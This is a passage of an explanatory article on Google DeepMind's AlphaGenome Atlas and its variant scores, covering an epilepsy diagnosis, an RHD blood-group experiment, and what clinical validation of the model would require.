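Žiga Avsec of Google DeepMind told reporters that the Atlas's predictions are, overall, less accurate than those of AlphaFold, the company's model for predicting protein structure. He considered the Atlas's predictions good enough to guide further studies but warned researchers not to treat them as "the universal truth". Scientific American called the Atlas "far less accurate" than AlphaFold's database.

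The comparison is useful because many biologists are used to trusting AlphaFold, and a researcher who trusts an Atlas score as much will make more mistakes. The comparison is rough, though, because predicting a protein's structure and predicting a variant's effect on a gene are different tasks, and their errors are measured differently.

The Atlas includes a catalogue of more than 2,500 short patterns of letters that recur across the genome, many of them binding sites. Julia Zeitlinger of the Stowers Institute for Medical Research, who used the Atlas to study transcription factors, said that four decades of experiments have validated only a tiny share of the patterns the model predicts. Most of the others may be real, but the model's predictions are so far the only evidence for them.

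Live Science's *Google DeepMind's latest AI tool promises a new era for genetics research* also reported that experts advised caution because the predictions are not always accurate. Greg Findlay of the Francis Crick Institute told Live Science that the Atlas looked like "a great resource". Live Science describes him as not involved in the Atlas, although Google DeepMind thanks him for support and feedback. Like Findlay, Jonathan Sebat, a psychiatric geneticist at the University of California, San Diego, was talking about research when he told Scientific American that his laboratory could save a lot of work by looking up predictions instead of computing them.

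Many more people may soon see AVI scores. Ewan Birney, director of EMBL's European Bioinformatics Institute, said that his organisation is working to add AVI to the Variant Effect Predictor, a program that geneticists widely use to annotate lists of variants. This would make it easier to compare AVI with other evidence, but it would also show the score to people who have never read the terms of use or the cautions that came with it.

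### A missed variant in an epilepsy case

The best example of the Atlas's value in diagnosis is the case of a patient with epileptic encephalopathy, a severe form of epilepsy that also impairs the brain's development or function. Earlier research had not found the cause. Laura Covill and Anne O'Donnell-Luria of the Broad Institute and their colleagues reranked the patient's variants with AVI and found one in DNM1, a gene that nerve cells need to pass signals to each other. Geneticists had already strongly linked this gene to the disease.

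About 69% of the variant's score came from splicing. AlphaGenome predicted that the changed letter creates a false splice site, so that the cell keeps some RNA letters it would normally cut out. The resulting protein would have 13 extra amino acids, coded by 39 extra letters. Because three letters code for one amino acid and 39 is a multiple of three, the rest of the protein would stay the same.

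The breakdown also helped explain why earlier tests had missed the variant. The false splice site affects a version of DNM1 found only in the brain. Doctors cannot normally sample a living patient's brain, so researchers had sequenced RNA from the patient's blood. Blood cells hardly use the relevant part of the gene, and the result was inconclusive. A prediction from DNA does not require a sample of the affected tissue.

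Google DeepMind reports that laboratory experiments confirmed the effect on splicing and found nearby variants with similar effects. According to Kahn, the researchers then reclassified the variant as "likely pathogenic", the second-highest of the five categories that laboratories commonly use. This category conventionally means more than 90% certainty that a variant causes disease.

The experiments showed that the variant changes the RNA, but not that the slightly longer protein causes epilepsy. For that step, geneticists could draw on earlier cases. Another research group had described a DNM1 variant, found in eight patients, that creates a false splice site and adds only two amino acids to the protein. DNM1 proteins work by joining together into larger structures, and altered copies can disrupt structures that also contain normal copies. The protein with 13 extra amino acids could plausibly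 do the same.

Google DeepMind writes in the abstract of its Atlas paper that the resource "helped solve" the case, which is a fair description. AVI drew the researchers' attention to a neglected variant, and AlphaGenome's predictions suggested what to test and in which version of the gene. The final classification also depended on the experiments and on what geneticists already knew about DNM1.

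The case also suited AlphaGenome, which is better at splicing than at distant enhancers. If the variant had been in an enhancer of a gene with no known link to epilepsy, the researchers would have found it much harder to confirm. Covill and O'Donnell-Luria co-wrote the Atlas paper. Kahn reports that the team re-examined several unsolved cases. Explaining an illness that nobody else could is impressive, but the success rate can't be calculated without the number of cases tried.

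### A blood-group gene

A second project tested predictions for RHD, a gene that matters in blood transfusion. The gene carries the instructions for a protein on the surface of red blood cells, and people with this protein are Rh-positive. If an Rh-negative person receives Rh-positive blood, their immune system can attack the donated cells. Some people have so little of the protein that standard tests can miss it.

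Changes to the protein-coding parts of the gene do not explain all of these differences. In a group of 2,493 Rh-negative blood donors in China, about 75% had lost the whole gene or had a coding change that disabled it. Up to 25% had changes in non-coding DNA, most of which affect splicing. Better predictions for non-coding variants could therefore make it easier to determine blood groups from DNA.

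In *AlphaGenome-enabled analysis of non-coding regulatory variants underlying RHD expression with wet-lab validation*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) used AlphaGenome to score changes in and around RHD. They looked for rare variants in population databases that nobody had studied in detail and that the model predicted would lower the gene's activity. They chose two sites 12 letters apart, just after the point where the cell starts copying the gene into RNA. AlphaGenome predicted a strong effect for one variant and a weak effect for the other.

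The team introduced each change into K562 leukaemia cells, which make the RHD protein. They used a base editor, a tool that converts one DNA letter into another without cutting both strands. They then measured the gene's RNA and used an antibody to measure the protein on the cells' surface. The first edit clearly reduced both. The second had a weaker effect, as the model had predicted.

This check is more demanding than comparing predictions with existing data, because the researchers made the predictions before doing the experiments. They also followed the effect beyond RNA to the protein that determines a person's blood group.

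The evidence is still thin. The base editor also changed other letters near the first site, so it is impossible to tell how much of the drop was due to the intended change. AlphaGenome predicted that these extra changes would lower RHD activity too, and Liu and colleagues regard them as informative. The description of the second edit is also inconsistent. The researchers report a "marked reduction" in expression for both edits, but write elsewhere that editing at lower-impact sites produced no meaningful change.

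With only two variants, random guessing would order them correctly half the time. Both sites are next to the start of the gene, where AlphaGenome tends to do best, and the model has tracks for the K562 cell line. The researchers acknowledge that a cell line cannot fully reproduce how red blood cells develop in the body. They did not test the variants in blood from people who carry them, so the study supports using AlphaGenome to choose experiments, but not yet to determine anyone's blood group.

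### What clinical validation would require

To validate AlphaGenome for medical use, researchers would first have to define a task more specific than "diagnosing genetic disease." A suitable task might be to identify variants that disrupt splicing in genes already linked to childhood epilepsy. The model could pass a test for that task but fail one for variants in distant enhancers, so doctors would need to know which result applied to their patient.

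Laboratories would have to agree on thresholds before they saw the results. Google DeepMind has not recommended a cut-off for AlphaGenome's scores, and AVI only ranks variants. A laboratory could decide to investigate every variant with an AVI of 20 or more, but it would not know how many of them cause disease without further testing.

The researchers would then measure error rates on variants from real patients. The test would need harmless variants as well as harmful ones, and none of them should have played a part in developing the score. It would also need to be large. If a model makes no mistakes on *n* independent variants, the highest error rate still compatible with that result, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is:

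highest error rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If both RHD predictions count as correct, *n* is 2 and the limit is about 78%. With 300 correct predictions and no mistakes, it falls to about 1%. Researchers would have to calculate the limit separately for harmful variants that the model misses and harmless ones that it flags, because the two errors have different consequences for patients.

The test should include people from different populations. Most genetic databases contain far more people of European ancestry than others. A harmless variant that is common in an under-represented population can look rare, and therefore suspicious, to a doctor who relies on those databases. Sun and colleagues compared AlphaGenome's accuracy in three groups, but they looked at gene expression in blood, not disease. A patient's other variants may also change the effect of the one being assessed, so some tests should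 use patients' own sequences instead of the reference genome.

Finally, geneticists would have to decide how much weight to give the score. They classify a variant by combining several kinds of evidence, such as how common it is, whether ill relatives also carry it and what laboratory experiments show. One way to combine them is to multiply odds:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more often a result occurs with harmful variants than with harmless ones. Suppose a variant has a 10% chance of being harmful, or odds of 1 to 9, and gets a score that 60% of harmful variants reach but only 6% of harmless ones, a ratio of 10. The odds become 10 to 9, a chance of about 53%, which is too uncertain for a diagnosis but high enough to justify an experiment. If an experiment with a ratio of 20 then confirms the predicted effect, the chance rises to about 96%,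 enough to make a diagnosis possible.

The calculation works only if the pieces of evidence are independent. AVI already includes conservation and AlphaMissense, so a geneticist who adds a separate conservation score counts some of the same evidence twice. If that score had a ratio of 3, the 53% in the example would rise to 77%, even though the score added little new information.

A validated test also has to stay the same. Google DeepMind recalibrated AlphaGenome's quantile scores in June 2026 and released AlphaGenome 2 in November. Gayoso and colleagues report better results for immune cells, but these do not show how often the new model would be right about a patient's disease. A hospital would have to validate each version separately and keep using the one it had tested. However, the 2025 terms for the downloadable model allow Google DeepMind to change the conditions with 14 days' notice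 or end a user's access.

The current terms could also hinder validation. A natural approach would be to train a program that combines AlphaGenome's scores with patients' symptoms and family histories. The ban on using the scores to train machine-learning models appears to prohibit this, even for a university hospital, unless Google gives permission.
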